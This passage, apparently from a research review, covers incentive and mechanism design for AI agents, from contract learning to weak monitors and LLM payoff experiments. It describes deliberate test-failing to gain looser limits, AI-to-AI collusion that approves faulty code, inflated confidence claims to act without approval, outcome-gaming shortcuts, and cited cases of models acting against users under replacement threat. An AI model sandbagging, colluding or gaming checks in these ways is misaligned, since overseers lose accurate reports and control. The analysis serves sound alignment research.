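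Yang and colleagues found in practice that the cost term pushed payments towards zero at the start of training, before either side had learned what payments could achieve. They therefore left the cost out in the Prisoner's Dilemma and gave it a tenth of the usual learning rate when updating the incentive function in the Escape Room. In their largest game, they multiplied it by 0.0001, so an agent that gave away 1 unit of reward lost almost nothing.

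The payments in these experiments are therefore more like a subsidy from the training program than a wage. An employer's choice of contract depends on what it has to pay, as when the company preferred easy work because the incentive for hard work cost too much. These experiments mostly lack that trade-off. Yang and colleagues list the cost and longer-term effects of payments among their open problems.

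#### Results

In 20 runs of the Escape Room, agents using the method came close to the highest possible total reward, which is 9 with two agents and 8 with three agents if two of them have to pull the lever. Agents with an ordinary "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely from run to run. Results also varied widely for LOLA, a 2018 method whose agents anticipate each other's learning, even after Yang and colleagues let its agents give rewards.

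The largest test was a game called Cleanup. Two agents collect apples worth 1 each, and the apples stop growing if too much waste builds up in a river. An agent has to leave the apples to clean the river, which lets the other stay and collect them. Ordinary learners learned to clean, but then competed for the apples. With the new method, one agent cleaned while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. Over five runs, these pairs collected significantly more apples than ordinary learners, and approached the score of a system trained directly to maximize the total.

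Yang and colleagues also tested which actions the apple collector rewarded by pairing it at intervals with scripted partners. After 10,000 episodes, it gave much more reward to a partner that removed waste than to one that fired its cleaning beam and missed. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. They suggest that it had forgotten the difference because its real partner had stopped missing. A partner that became careless could then have collected rewards without removing any waste. This is the ordinary problem of moral hazard, except that it arose from the training of the agent giving the rewards.

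Another result shows how different these payments are from wages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Yang and colleagues paired an agent that could pay with an ordinary learner that could not. The payer defected while its payments trained the other agent to cooperate, and their combined reward from the game was close to −3. The cooperating agent therefore got about −3 from the game, worse than the −2 it would have got if both had defected.

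A person might accept this for a payment above 1. But these payments had no value outside the recipient's training, and the payer lost nothing by making them. If a company had deployed the recipient to do well in the game, a competitor's agent would have trained it to lose. The recipient had no way to refuse the payments. Yang and colleagues say that how to stop agents from exploiting others this way is still an open question.

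### Contracts agreed before the game

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL*, let agents agree on payments before they play. One agent proposes a contract, a rule stating what each agent will pay or receive in each situation, and the others accept or reject it. If all accept, the contract binds everyone for the whole game; otherwise they play without payments.

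Christoffersen and colleagues use a contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma under which a player who defects transfers 1.5 of its reward to the other. With the rewards above, this contract changes a player's result as follows.

| Outcome | Without the contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | −1 |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | 0 | −1.5 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | −3 | −1.5 |
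| Both defect | −2 | −2 |

If the partner cooperates, a player now gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by defecting. If the partner defects, the player gets −1.5 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Cooperation is therefore the dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the partner does, and when both players cooperate, neither makes a payment.

#### The theorem

Christoffersen and colleagues prove the general result that if the space of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximizes the players' total reward. In such an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best response from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out.

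A self-interested proposer does best by offering a contract that makes the players' total reward as large as possible. Each of the other players will reject a contract that gives it less than it would get without one, so the proposer gives them that amount and keeps the rest.

The argument relies on several conditions:

- The game is fully observable, so a contract can specify payments for any state and any action.
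- The contract space includes payments large enough to deter every departure from the joint plan.
- One agent makes a single proposal. The result fails if several agents can propose contracts.
- The payments are binding.

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase similarly argued that people who can bargain without cost and hold one another to the agreement will reach an efficient outcome. The theorem gives a precise version of his argument for a class of games that includes those used in reinforcement learning. Economics contributed both the idea and the form of the argument here, more than it contributed to Learning to Incentivize Others.

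#### Who gains, and by whose measure

An efficient contract can still be unfair, because the proposer takes the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer could add a clause requiring its partner to give it 1 unit of reward whatever happens. Both players would still cooperate, leaving the proposer with 0 and the partner with −2. The partner would also get −2 if it rejected the contract and both defected, so it accepts under the usual convention for ties. Cooperation raises the total reward by 2, all of which goes to the proposer. If such agents acted for different people, who benefited would depend on whose agent proposed the contract.

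The total in the theorem is also the sum of the agents' own rewards, which may not reflect what people want. Suppose one AI system, the writer, earns 3 whenever a second system, the checker, approves its code, and the checker earns 1 for each fault it reports. If the code has one fault, an honest report gives the writer 0 and the checker 1, while approval gives the writer 3 and the checker 0, a larger total. The writer can therefore offer to transfer 1 to the checker in exchange for approval, which leaves the checker no worse off and the writer with 2. By the theorem, two rational agents that can sign such a contract will do so, and the person relying on the checker will get faulty code.

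Economists have studied this kind of collusion since Jean Tirole's 1986 work on organizations. Such collusion suggests that contracts between agents help people only to the extent that the agents' rewards already reflect what people value. These contracts address conflict between agents but can make reward misspecification worse.

#### Why the agents needed special training

The theorem describes what rational players would do, but a reinforcement learner has to discover good contracts by trial and error. At first, agents behave much the same under good and bad contracts because they haven't yet learned to respond to either. The proposer therefore has no reason to keep offering a good contract, and the others have no reason to accept it.

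Christoffersen and colleagues get around this with Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning. The agents first practise the game under many contracts, so that they learn to take the contract into account when they act. They then learn which contracts to propose and accept. The name refers to multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one system learns to act well under many weightings of its goals. Here, each contract gives the agents a different set of rewards.

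The tests covered simple one-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. Christoffersen and colleagues report the scores in bar charts and verbal comparisons, so the exact size of the gains is hard to determine. The contracts came from small families that the researchers designed by hand. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes these families as a compromise between generality and tractability, and as an effective tool against social dilemmas.

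The compromise is necessary because a fully general contract would quickly become too large. Even in the two-agent Escape Room, where each agent can be in three places and has three moves, it would have to specify payments for 81 cases (9 combinations of places times 9 of moves). A grid with apples, waste and two moving agents has far too many cases to list, so the experiments could not meet the theorem's condition.

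The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), extends the theory to contract spaces too limited for the theorem to apply. It shows that a richer space leads to higher total reward, even if agents see only part of the situation. A designer therefore has to weigh the better contracts in a larger space against the difficulty of finding them.

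### A designer outside the game

Someone outside the game can also set the payments. The best-known early example is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues at Salesforce introduced in 2020. In their simulation, workers with different skills gathered materials, traded them and built houses. A planner, also a reinforcement learner, set income tax rates and divided the revenue equally among the workers, aiming to balance equality and productivity.

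Zheng and colleagues reported that the learned taxes improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over the main baseline, a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. The formula calculates tax rates from the distribution of incomes and how strongly earnings respond to tax. It comes from a simpler model in which people decide how much to earn, so part of the improvement probably came from the formula's poor fit to the simulation. The simulation was also simplified. Workers learned to reduce their tax by shifting income between periods, but they could not hide income because taxes were collected automatically.

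#### A principal that pays for outcomes

Ivanov and colleagues stay closer to contract theory. Their principal observes outcomes but not actions, and offers the agent a new contract in each state of the game. Their paper gives a two-stage example. In each stage, the agent can work at a cost of 0.8, which produces a good outcome with probability 0.9, or shirk at no cost, which produces one with probability 0.1. A good outcome is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal.

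In a single stage, the cheapest contract that induces work pays 1 for a good outcome. Work raises the probability of that outcome, and so the agent's expected pay, by 0.8, which equals the cost of working. The principal expects 0.9 × (1.56 − 1) ≈ 0.5, and the agent earns a rent of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Over both stages, the principal expects about 1.

The principal could do a little better by threatening to offer no contract in the second stage after a bad outcome in the first. The agent would then risk losing its second-stage rent of 0.1, so it would work in the first stage for a payment of only 0.9, and the principal would expect about 1.06 in total. But after a bad outcome, the principal would expect 0.5 from offering the usual contract and only about 0.16 from carrying out the threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium therefore excludes the threat.

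To find the equilibrium, Ivanov and colleagues fix the principal's contracts and compute the agent's best response, then fix the agent's policy and compute the best contracts, and repeat. They prove that this takes at most T + 1 rounds for a game with T steps. The first round settles the last step, where there is no future to consider, the next settles the step before it, and so on back to the beginning.

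For larger games, the method uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-run value of each action. The principal learns which agent action is best for it in each state, then uses a linear program to find the cheapest payments that induce that action, as in the basic theory. The program requires the agent's internal estimates of each action's value, so the principal needs access to them during training.

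Ivanov and colleagues then tested the principal on agents whose internals it could not observe. In randomly generated games with two actions at each point, the principal earned within 1% to 2% of the optimum, although it recommended the best action in only about 90% of states. Optimal contracts leave the agent almost indifferent between actions, so small errors can change its behaviour. Ivanov and colleagues prove that paying the agent slightly more, which they call nudging, can limit the effect of these errors.

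#### The Coin Game

The main experiment by Ivanov and colleagues was the Coin Game, a standard social dilemma in which a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid for 50 steps. An agent gets a reward of 1 for collecting a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. The agents' total reward is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone. The principal can see what both agents do, so there is no hidden action. It looks for payments that make cooperation each agent's best policy whatever the other does. The researchers call such payments incentive compatible. This requirement is stronger than an ordinary equilibrium, and it removes the need to predict which of several equilibria the agents will settle on.

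On a 7 × 7 grid, the principal reached the same total reward during training as fully cooperative agents, while paying out a little over 30% of it. New agents trained from scratch under the principal's payments reached a similar total, received a similar share of it, and followed the principal's recommendations in about 80% to 90% of states. A simpler scheme with the same budget, which gave the agents a fixed share of the total, did much worse because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

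This is good evidence that targeted payments do more than a crude bonus of the same size, and that the principal's scheme can work on agents it did not train with. As in Learning to Incentivize Others, however, payments cost the principal little, because its reward counted each unit of the agents' total ten times as much as each unit it paid out. Ivanov and colleagues chose this weighting to make saving money secondary to raising the total. On a smaller grid, the method worked well only with a form of nudging.

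### An agent with the wrong picture of the world

These methods assume that the agent understands how its actions affect the world. A contractor who slightly misjudges how likely easy work is to succeed can respond badly to a contract that would be optimal if its beliefs were accurate. In *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) asked what a principal should do if it knows the true probabilities but the agent does not.

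If the principal also knows what the agent believes, the usual linear program needs only a small change. The principal uses the agent's probabilities to work out which payments will induce an action, and the true probabilities to work out what those payments will cost. In tests on 20 small random problems, principals promised more in total to agents with wrong beliefs than to agents with accurate ones, but paid out less and ended up better off. The agents with wrong beliefs overestimated what they would earn.

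The original contractor example can show how this happens. When the contractor's beliefs are accurate, the company has to pay 5 for success, which costs it 4 on average and leaves it 5.6. Now suppose that clients publicly praise one project in ten, however hard the contractor works, but the contractor wrongly believes that hard work raises the chance to three in ten. The company can promise 10 for public praise and nothing for success alone. The contractor expects 1 from either hard work (0.3 × 10 − 2) or easy work (0.1 × 10), and works hard. On average, the company pays only 1 and keeps 8.6, while the contractor loses 1.

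This is exploitation when the agent is a human worker, but with an AI system the main concern is probably that the arrangement works only while the agent is wrong. An agent that learned the true probabilities would stop working hard. Yılmaz and colleagues' experiments do not test how long such a contract lasts, because the agent's beliefs never change.

Usually the principal would have to learn the agent's beliefs. Yılmaz and colleagues give it a list of about 300 possible models of the world, one of which the agent is using. In each of 200 episodes, the principal picks a model with probability equal to its current belief that the agent is using it, and offers the contract that would be best if so. It then updates its beliefs from the agent's actions. What happens next in the world doesn't help, because it depends on the true model rather than the agent's beliefs.

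When each episode had three steps, the principal eventually identified the agent's model. With only one step per episode, it sometimes settled on the wrong model because some situations rarely came up. When the researchers left the agent's true model out of the list, the principal kept considering several candidates without settling on one, although it lost less if the list contained models close to the true one. An assistant with an incomplete list of its user's possible goals has a similar difficulty.

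Even small errors about the agent's beliefs could greatly reduce the principal's payoff, and similar errors could have quite different effects. This agrees with what Ivanov and colleagues say about near-indifferent agents. The study tests an assumption that earlier studies did not, but its random problems have only five states and three actions, far fewer than the Coin Game. The learning method has no proven guarantee yet. It also doesn't yet deal with moral hazard, because the principal observes the agent's actions and knows what each one costs the agent.

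### Payments that nobody can refuse to make

In all the multi-agent experiments, a program adds the payments to the learners' rewards, so no agent can sign a contract and then default on it. The researchers therefore don't have to explain who would enforce the contract. If a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma could keep the 1.5 it owed, both players would defect, as they did without the contract.

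Enforcement can be imperfect. If a defector has to pay 1.5 with probability q, defecting gains 1 and costs 1.5 × q on average, so cooperation remains the best choice when q is above two thirds. With a payment of 3, q only has to be above one third. Larger payments would therefore allow weaker enforcement, but mistakenly accusing a cooperator would cost more.

For agents that belong to different companies, an outside platform could hold deposits and pay them out according to the contract. These payments would be money rather than reward, so they would change an agent's behaviour only if its policy already responded to money or its owner used the payments to train it. In the experiments, the learners respond because the payments directly change their parameters. Language models that act for users have already finished most of their training, so researchers have to measure separately how they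 respond to contracts.

*Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes a less centralized method, in which agents send one another tokens of acknowledgment as they learn, using only local information. The paper also tests the method with agents that depart from the protocol. This addresses cheating more directly than a contract that cannot fail, though the agents still have to count the tokens as reward.

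### Seeing inside the other learners

The second limit is how much one party must know about another. Learning to Incentivize Others differentiates through the recipient's learning step, so its basic form needs the recipient's parameters and gradients. Yang and colleagues also built a version in which each agent estimates the other's policy from its behaviour and simulates its learning. This version solved the Escape Room with two and three agents, but more slowly. It still requires an agent to know the other's observations and rewards, and that the other is a reinforcement learner.

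Yang and colleagues argue that this information would be available in any setting where payments make sense, since nobody can sensibly reward behaviour they cannot observe. This is plausible for actions, but an employer can pay a worker by results without knowing everything the worker sees or wants.

A developer that trains all the agents itself would have the necessary access to their parameters, but it would need payments less because it could train every agent on the total reward. Yang and colleagues reject that approach for large populations, where it scales badly, and for agents whose owners have separate interests. But owners with separate interests are the least likely to give each other access to their agents' parameters.

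Ivanov and colleagues partly address this by training the principal with access to the agents and then testing it without that access. A principal could practise on agents it controls and offer the resulting contracts to agents it has never seen. In their Coin Game test, the new agents used the same kind of learning algorithm as the training agents. A principal might do worse with agents that learn differently or have stopped learning.

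## Mechanisms for language-model agents with unknown preferences

A deployed language model has mostly stopped learning, and the company using it may not know its abilities or the preferences it acquired in training. Economists would treat this as adverse selection and look for rules under which the agent does best by revealing its private information. Applying this approach to language models requires a theory that covers unknown abilities as well as unknown preferences, and evidence that the models respond to incentives.

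### Hidden but not faked

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) set out a theory of mechanisms for agents with unknown preferences in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a paper they call preliminary. In their model, an agent's type consists of its preferences, the actions it can take, its beliefs about the world, and the quality of the information it will receive before acting. The designer assigns probabilities to the possible types but doesn't know which one the agent has.

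The agent first reports a type. The mechanism then recommends what the agent should do in each situation it might meet, and attaches a reward to each action. A reward of minus infinity bans the action. Finally, the agent learns more about its situation and acts. Test scores, a record of good behaviour on probation and conduct during training all count as reports, because developers use them to decide what a system may do.

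An agent can hide an ability by failing a test on purpose, but it cannot pass a test that requires an ability it lacks. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the revelation principle still holds under this restriction, provided that each agent also does best by following a recommendation it can carry out. The mechanism has to ensure honesty and obedience together, because otherwise an agent could claim to be weak, receive loose permissions, and then use the ability it had concealed.

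If the agent has finitely many possible types, a linear program can check whether any set of rewards would support a given plan for all of them. Finding the best plan is much harder in general. The agent also need not understand the game to exploit it. If developers retrain or discard the systems they catch misbehaving, the remaining systems will tend to misbehave only where nobody catches them.

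### Correcting a bias with a reward

Most of the paper's examples use one setting. The right action is a number that only the agent can see, and the human loses the square of the distance between the agent's action and that number. The agent would like to overshoot the number by b, its bias, so its payoff from overshooting by m is −(m − b)².

An agent with a bias of 2 overshoots the target by 2, so the human loses 4. If the designer adds a reward of −4m, where m is the overshoot, the agent maximizes −(m − 2)² − 4m, which is highest at m = 0, and the human loses nothing. The designer can do this without seeing the target. Because the agent cannot change the target, a reward of −4 for each unit of the action has the same effect. In general, a reward of −2t × m leaves an agent with bias b overshooting by b − t. If the designer sets t at 2 but the true bias is 3, the agent overshoots by 1 and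 the human loses 1.

A reward can therefore cancel the expected bias, but not the loss from the designer's uncertainty about it. If the bias is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average loss is 5 with no correction and 1 with a correction for 2. The designer might try to remove the remaining loss by letting the agent choose between a correction for 1 and a correction for 3. The agent's payoffs from these corrections are as follows.

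| Agent's true bias | Correction for a bias of 1 | Correction for a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | −5 | −9 |

Each agent prefers the correction meant for the other. To make the more biased agent accept the stronger correction, the designer would have to attach a payment of at least 4 to that correction. The less biased agent already prefers the stronger correction by 4, and the payment would only increase that preference, so no payment can separate the two agents. Bergemann and colleagues prove a similar result for permissions. If every agent can make every report and no bias is too large, one limit for all agents does at least as well as any menu of limits.

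### When testing helps

A test of ability changes the problem because some agents cannot pass it. Suppose that the right action is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the designer controls the agent only by capping its actions, as with a spending limit. If the designer ignored the agent and always chose 0.5, the average loss would be 0.083. For an agent with a known bias b, the best cap is 1 − b, so the cap should be lower for a more biased agent.

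Suppose two systems are equally common. The weaker one cannot take actions above 0.8, and the stronger one can take any action. One has a bias of 0.1, for which the best cap is 0.9, and the other has a bias of 0.4, for which the best cap is 0.6. The outcome depends on which system has which bias.

| Case | Weaker system's cap | Stronger system's cap | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger is less biased, caps depend on a test | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.042 |
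| Stronger is less biased, one cap for both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.047 |
| Stronger is more biased, caps depend on a test | 0.8 | 0.8, after failing on purpose | 0.049 |
| Stronger is more biased, one cap for both | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.047 |

When the stronger system is less biased, it has no reason to hide its ability, because passing the test earns it a looser cap. The weaker system would like that cap too but cannot pass, so the designer does as well as if it knew both biases. When the stronger system is more biased, the designer would like to give it the tighter cap, so the system deliberately fails the test to get the looser one. The designer then does better to ignore the score and set one cap for both systems.

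Bergemann and colleagues derive these results for a range of abilities. If middling systems are the most biased, the best policy gives a band of them the same cap and loosens it only for systems that demonstrate greater ability. The results assume that ability determines bias exactly and that the designer knows how. If two equally capable systems can have different biases, a test of ability cannot distinguish them. Developers also do not know whether more capable systems are more or less biased, and the theory cannot be used to find out.

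In the same setting, a cap can help more when the system's bias is uncertain. Suppose one system has a known bias of 0.3 and another has a bias equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.42. Without a cap, the average loss is 0.09 for both. The best cap is 0.7 for both, and it lowers the loss to 0.054 for the predictable system and 0.047 for the unpredictable one, because it restrains the unpredictable system most when its bias is 0.42. A designer who can impose limits may therefore reasonably accept more uncertainty in exchange for a lower average bias. Even so, Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for symmetric uncertainty of this kind, reducing either the average bias or the uncertainty makes it more valuable to reduce the other.

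### Agents that report on one another

With several agents, the designer can check one agent's report against another's. In an example from the paper, the state is good or bad with equal probability. Both agents see a high signal in the good state, while in the bad state one of them, chosen at random, sees a high signal and the other a low one. The human wants both agents to act only in the good state, but the agents always want to act. An agent that sees a high signal believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other saw one too, and an agent that sees a low signal is certain that the other saw a high one. The designer scores each agent's report by how well the beliefs that go with it predict the other agent's report.

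| Agent reports | Other agent reports high | Other agent reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Low | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with a high signal expects 5/9 from honesty and 1/3 from lying, and an agent with a low signal expects 1 from honesty and 7/9 from lying. Honesty is better by 2/9 in both cases. The designer then offsets the agents' preference for action with an equal deduction, bans everything except the intended action, and gets what the human wants every time.

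Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works for any rule the agents are able to carry out, as long as no two types have the same beliefs about the other agents. The result is this strong because the designer can make rewards as large as necessary without spending anything. If two types have nearly the same beliefs, honesty might raise an agent's score by only 0.001. If lying could bring it 10, the designer has to multiply the scores by at least 10,000. An employer could not pay such sums for a worker's report, but a developer can write any number into a training reward. After training, the designer loses this advantage and would need something else that the model values and that can be given without limit.

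The theorem also guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium. The example has a bad equilibrium too, in which one agent always reports a low signal and the other always reports a high one. Neither gains by changing its report, given what the other does. The agents then never act, so the human gets the right outcome only in the bad state, half the time. The paper leaves ruling out such equilibria, and collusion between agents, to later work. It also assumes that the designer knows exactly what each type believes. It compares its scheme with a 2026 experiment by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, which relied instead on an expert model's predictions of what other models would answer. Training on scores based on those predictions recovered most of the accuracy that language models had lost when the researchers trained them to deceive.

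Another of the paper's mechanisms makes each agent's reward depend on the gap between two agents' actions. Suppose the designer knows that the agents have exactly opposite biases but not how large they are. The gap reveals the size of the biases, so the reward can correct both agents at once. With biases of 2 and −2, this can cut the total loss from 8 to 0.08, or to any smaller amount above zero. The mechanism requires knowing exactly how the two biases are related, which a developer would rarely know.

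#### Reports that earn permission

Designers often want an agent's report to decide what it may do, but then a scoring rule that would otherwise reward honesty can stop doing so. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that state how confident they are and may act without approval if their stated confidence is high enough. The Brier score penalizes the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so honesty is best if nothing else depends on the statement.

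Suppose that an agent may act alone if it claims at least 90% confidence, and that acting alone is worth 0.04 to it. If its true chance of success is 80%, claiming 90% raises its expected penalty by only 0.1², or 0.01, so it exaggerates, as does every agent with a true chance between 70% and 90%. Multiplying the penalty by 100 narrows that range to between 88% and 90%, but no finite multiplier eliminates it. The large multiplier in the peer-scoring theorem prevents all lying only because there is a finite number of types, which keeps their beliefs a minimum distance apart.

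Lovén and colleagues tested their predictions in 540 configurations of an experiment that picked the highest-scoring of several sampled outputs. All five hypotheses held, and the results recurred in two further families of open-weight models. The experiment shows what selection on such a reward favours, but not that a model would exaggerate to gain freedom without that selection.

### A weak monitor with its own bias

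Developers increasingly use a weaker but more trusted model to supervise a stronger one. Bergemann and colleagues model a monitor that can see the stronger agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but not the right action. The monitor may also have its own bias, which the human knows. For a monitor with a bias of 0.1, their formulas give the following losses for the human.

| What the monitor may do | Loss if the agent is unbiased | Loss if the agent's bias is 0.3 |
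|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or replace it with a fixed action | 0 | 0.090 |
| Limit the agent's actions | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Set the agent's rewards | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A monitor that sets rewards can correct the agent exactly, but towards the monitor's own goal, so the human loses 0.1² whether or not the agent is biased. If the chance that the agent is biased is below about 9%, the human should only let the monitor approve or reject. Above about 12%, the human should let it set rewards. Between those values, limits on actions are best.

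The human can do better by offering the monitor a menu of reward schedules, one for each bias the agent might have. Each schedule cancels the bias it is meant for and includes an extreme action that the agent would take only if the monitor picked the wrong schedule. Suppose the agent's bias is 0.3 and the monitor picks the schedule for 0.2. The agent then overshoots by 0.1, which is what the monitor wants, but whenever the right action is above 0.9 it takes an extreme action such as 1.8 instead. The monitor's average loss is about 0.056, compared with 0.01 under the right schedule, so it does better to pick the right one. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the human then gets exactly the right action and needs to know only an upper bound on the monitor's bias.

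The proof assumes that the monitor measures the agent's bias perfectly. If the monitor mistakes a bias of 0.3 for 0.2, the agent still jumps to 1.8 in a tenth of cases, and the human's average loss is about 0.081, almost as bad as doing without the agent. Under the plain reward correction, the same error by an unbiased monitor would cause a loss of 0.01. The threat that deters the monitor from lying also harms the human when the monitor makes an honest mistake, and such mistakes seem likely when the monitor is the weaker model.

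### Do language models follow the payoffs?

All of these mechanisms assume that changing an agent's reward changes its behavior. Phelps and Ranson tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by varying what each participant knew. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) instead varied the payoffs, finely enough to compare each model's choices with contract theory's predictions.

In Malenfant's game, each of two agents has a case with several options. One option is unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. An agent can answer an easy question and earn 0.35, or give that up and pay a fee to look up the hazard in its partner's case and post a warning. The pair succeeds only if both agents choose the best safe option. This is moral hazard in a team, as Holmström described it in 1982, because one agent pays for a check that mostly benefits the other.

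#### The test with a scripted partner

To isolate the incentive, Malenfant fixed the partner's behaviour so that the pair succeeded if the tested model looked up the hazard and failed otherwise. Success was worth 1 in total, and the model received a share of it. With a fee of 0.10, the lookup costs 0.45, so a model that cares only about its own payoff should do it when its share is above 45%. The pair gains from the lookup at any share. Malenfant varied the share and used nine fees, for 3,015 decisions per model.

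Three models switched close to the predicted point. The table shows how often they did the lookup when it left them 0.05 worse off, no better or worse off, and 0.05 better off. The error is the average distance between the predicted share and the share at which the model began to do the lookup more than half the time.

| Model | 0.05 worse off | No difference | 0.05 better off | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
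| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0.024 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did the lookup more than half the time at every share and fee. Muse did it 23 percentage points more often at high shares than at low ones. For Fable the difference was under 5 points, and the fee made no clear difference. Fable did the lookup in 97.9% of the decisions where it lost by doing so. Opus did it in 46.3% of such decisions, compared with 14.8% just below the switching point, so it must have been more likely to do the lookup in at least some cases where it lost more, which is not visible from its small average error.

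Malenfant also checked whether the models understood which choice paid them more, and all five were right at least 99.7% of the time, so these choices were not arithmetic mistakes. Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss and explained that they wanted to keep the other agent from making an unsafe choice. In the terms of Bergemann and colleagues, they had a preference that the stated payoffs left out. In the quadratic model, a given reward changes an agent's action by the same amount whatever its bias. Fable's choices hardly changed, but a yes-or-no choice can hide some response, because an agent with a strong enough preference gives the same answer until the reward outweighs that preference.

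#### The full game

Without the scripted partner, the models behaved differently. Each agent receives 0.65 minus the fee if both do the lookup and 0.35 if neither does, so both gain from doing the lookups when the fee is below 0.30. But if an agent expects its partner to do the lookup, it does better by keeping the easy reward once the fee is above 0.15.

Sol did the lookup 98.9% of the time at a fee of 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. This pattern is more consistent with Sol comparing what the pair would earn than with selfish play. Opus also did the lookup less often as the fee rose, from 100% with no fee to 45.6% at 0.30 and 13.3% at 0.40. Fable, which had almost ignored the fee with the scripted partner, did the lookup 55.6% of the time when it was free and 5.6% at a fee of 0.15, and its pairs never succeeded. How strongly a model responds to incentives in one setting may therefore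 be a poor guide to how it responds in another. The full game is also a smaller test, with three runs of 15 episodes at each fee.

As the fee rose, Muse's lookup rate fell from 76.7% to 3.3%, but the share of its answers in the required format also fell, from 72.2% to 3.3%. Muse did not switch to collecting the easy reward, so confusion caused at least part of the drop in lookups. Weaker models often failed before incentives could affect their choices. Of the 14 open-weight models that Malenfant tested at the standard fee of 0.10, eight never succeeded as a team, whereas random play succeeded 11.7% of the time. Mistral NeMo 12B followed the format in only 7.4% of cases.

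#### Rewarding the result

Malenfant then used GEPA, a method in which a model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions to raise its score. With Muse, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but lookups fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the original game, the option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one. Muse's rewritten instructions were to avoid that option and take the next best, so it no longer needed the information. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke the link between value and hazard, and to zero when he reversed it.

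Opus reached 100% with three different sets of instructions, so a principal who saw only the results could not have told them apart. One set told it to do the lookup every time and kept working when the link changed. The other two relied on the shortcut and failed, as Muse's did. Malenfant's method, CREDIT, trains on sets of cases that look identical but have different hazards, so no visible clue can solve all of them. After this training, Muse and Opus did the lookups and succeeded under all three arrangements.

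### Wording, resources and pay

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* proposes a general measure of response, the percentage change in return on investment for each 1% change in some feature of the contract. It reports that raising an agent's bonus by half increased the return by only 1.7%, while sharply cutting the agent's authority to act reduced the return by about 75%. These figures come from a simulator in which an equation sets how hard the agent works, so they don't show how a language model reacts to a bonus.

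The paper also tests real models in 240 runs on 60 tasks, such as scheduling and looking up facts in documents. In half of the runs, the prompt said that the model's bonus and continued employment depended on success. Half of the runs used a more generous arrangement, which sent the more valuable tasks to a larger model with a bigger thinking budget and allowed one retry with feedback on every task.

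| Prompt | One small model, one attempt | Larger model for valuable tasks, one retry |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90.0% | 100% |
| Bonus and employment at stake | 86.7% | 100% |

The threat and the promise made no detectable difference, but the small model failed only six tasks under the neutral prompt, all in scheduling, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement. The extra resources did help, at 4.8 times the cost, but a larger model with a second attempt should do better whether or not anything motivates it. The paper notes that the experiment varied wording and resources and did not pay the models.

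The two experiments are compatible because they used different kinds of payoff. Malenfant's models received exact numbers in a game whose object was to score, and Malenfant describes the private payoff as an objective assigned to the model, so a model that follows those numbers may simply be doing what the prompt asks. The bonus in the other experiment was a vague promise that changed nothing about the task. Neither experiment gave a model something it wanted for its own sake, so neither shows that a designer could use rewards to outweigh a preference the model already has. The closest evidence is Fable's behaviour with the scripted partner, where the stated payoffs had almost no effect.

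### Supervisors and sub-agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a position paper from January 2026, argues that a model that delegates subtasks to other models is like an employer. It sets two conditions, that the sub-agents know things the supervisor does not and that their goals differ from the supervisor's. It argues that the first nearly always holds, because each sub-agent has read different text, its parameters are hard to interpret, and it may not reveal its reasoning. For the second, it relies on simulations in which models acted against their users when threatened with replacement. It recommends better monitoring or outcome-based feedback to deal with hidden actions, and stricter screening to deal with hidden types.

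Malenfant's results support this for some models. A supervisor that gave Sol or Nemotron slightly less than the predicted share would get almost no checking from them, as moral hazard theory implies. Fable and Opus, however, gave up their own points to protect another agent, a departure from their assigned goal that models of shirking do not allow for. Rewarding Fable more for lookups would have made very little difference with the scripted partner, since it did nearly all of them anyway. Feedback based on outcomes produced Muse's shortcut, which would have passed as good work until the hazards changed. Screening by ability helps only if the more capable sub-agents are also better behaved, which nobody has established.

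If stating a payoff is enough to make Sol do a check, a plain instruction to do the check would probably work too. Incentives would be most useful with a sub-agent that understands an instruction but has some reason of its own not to follow it. Malenfant's game included no such agent, and the simulations cited in the position paper did not test whether a contract would have changed the models' behavior.

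## Whether results about rational agents hold for trained systems

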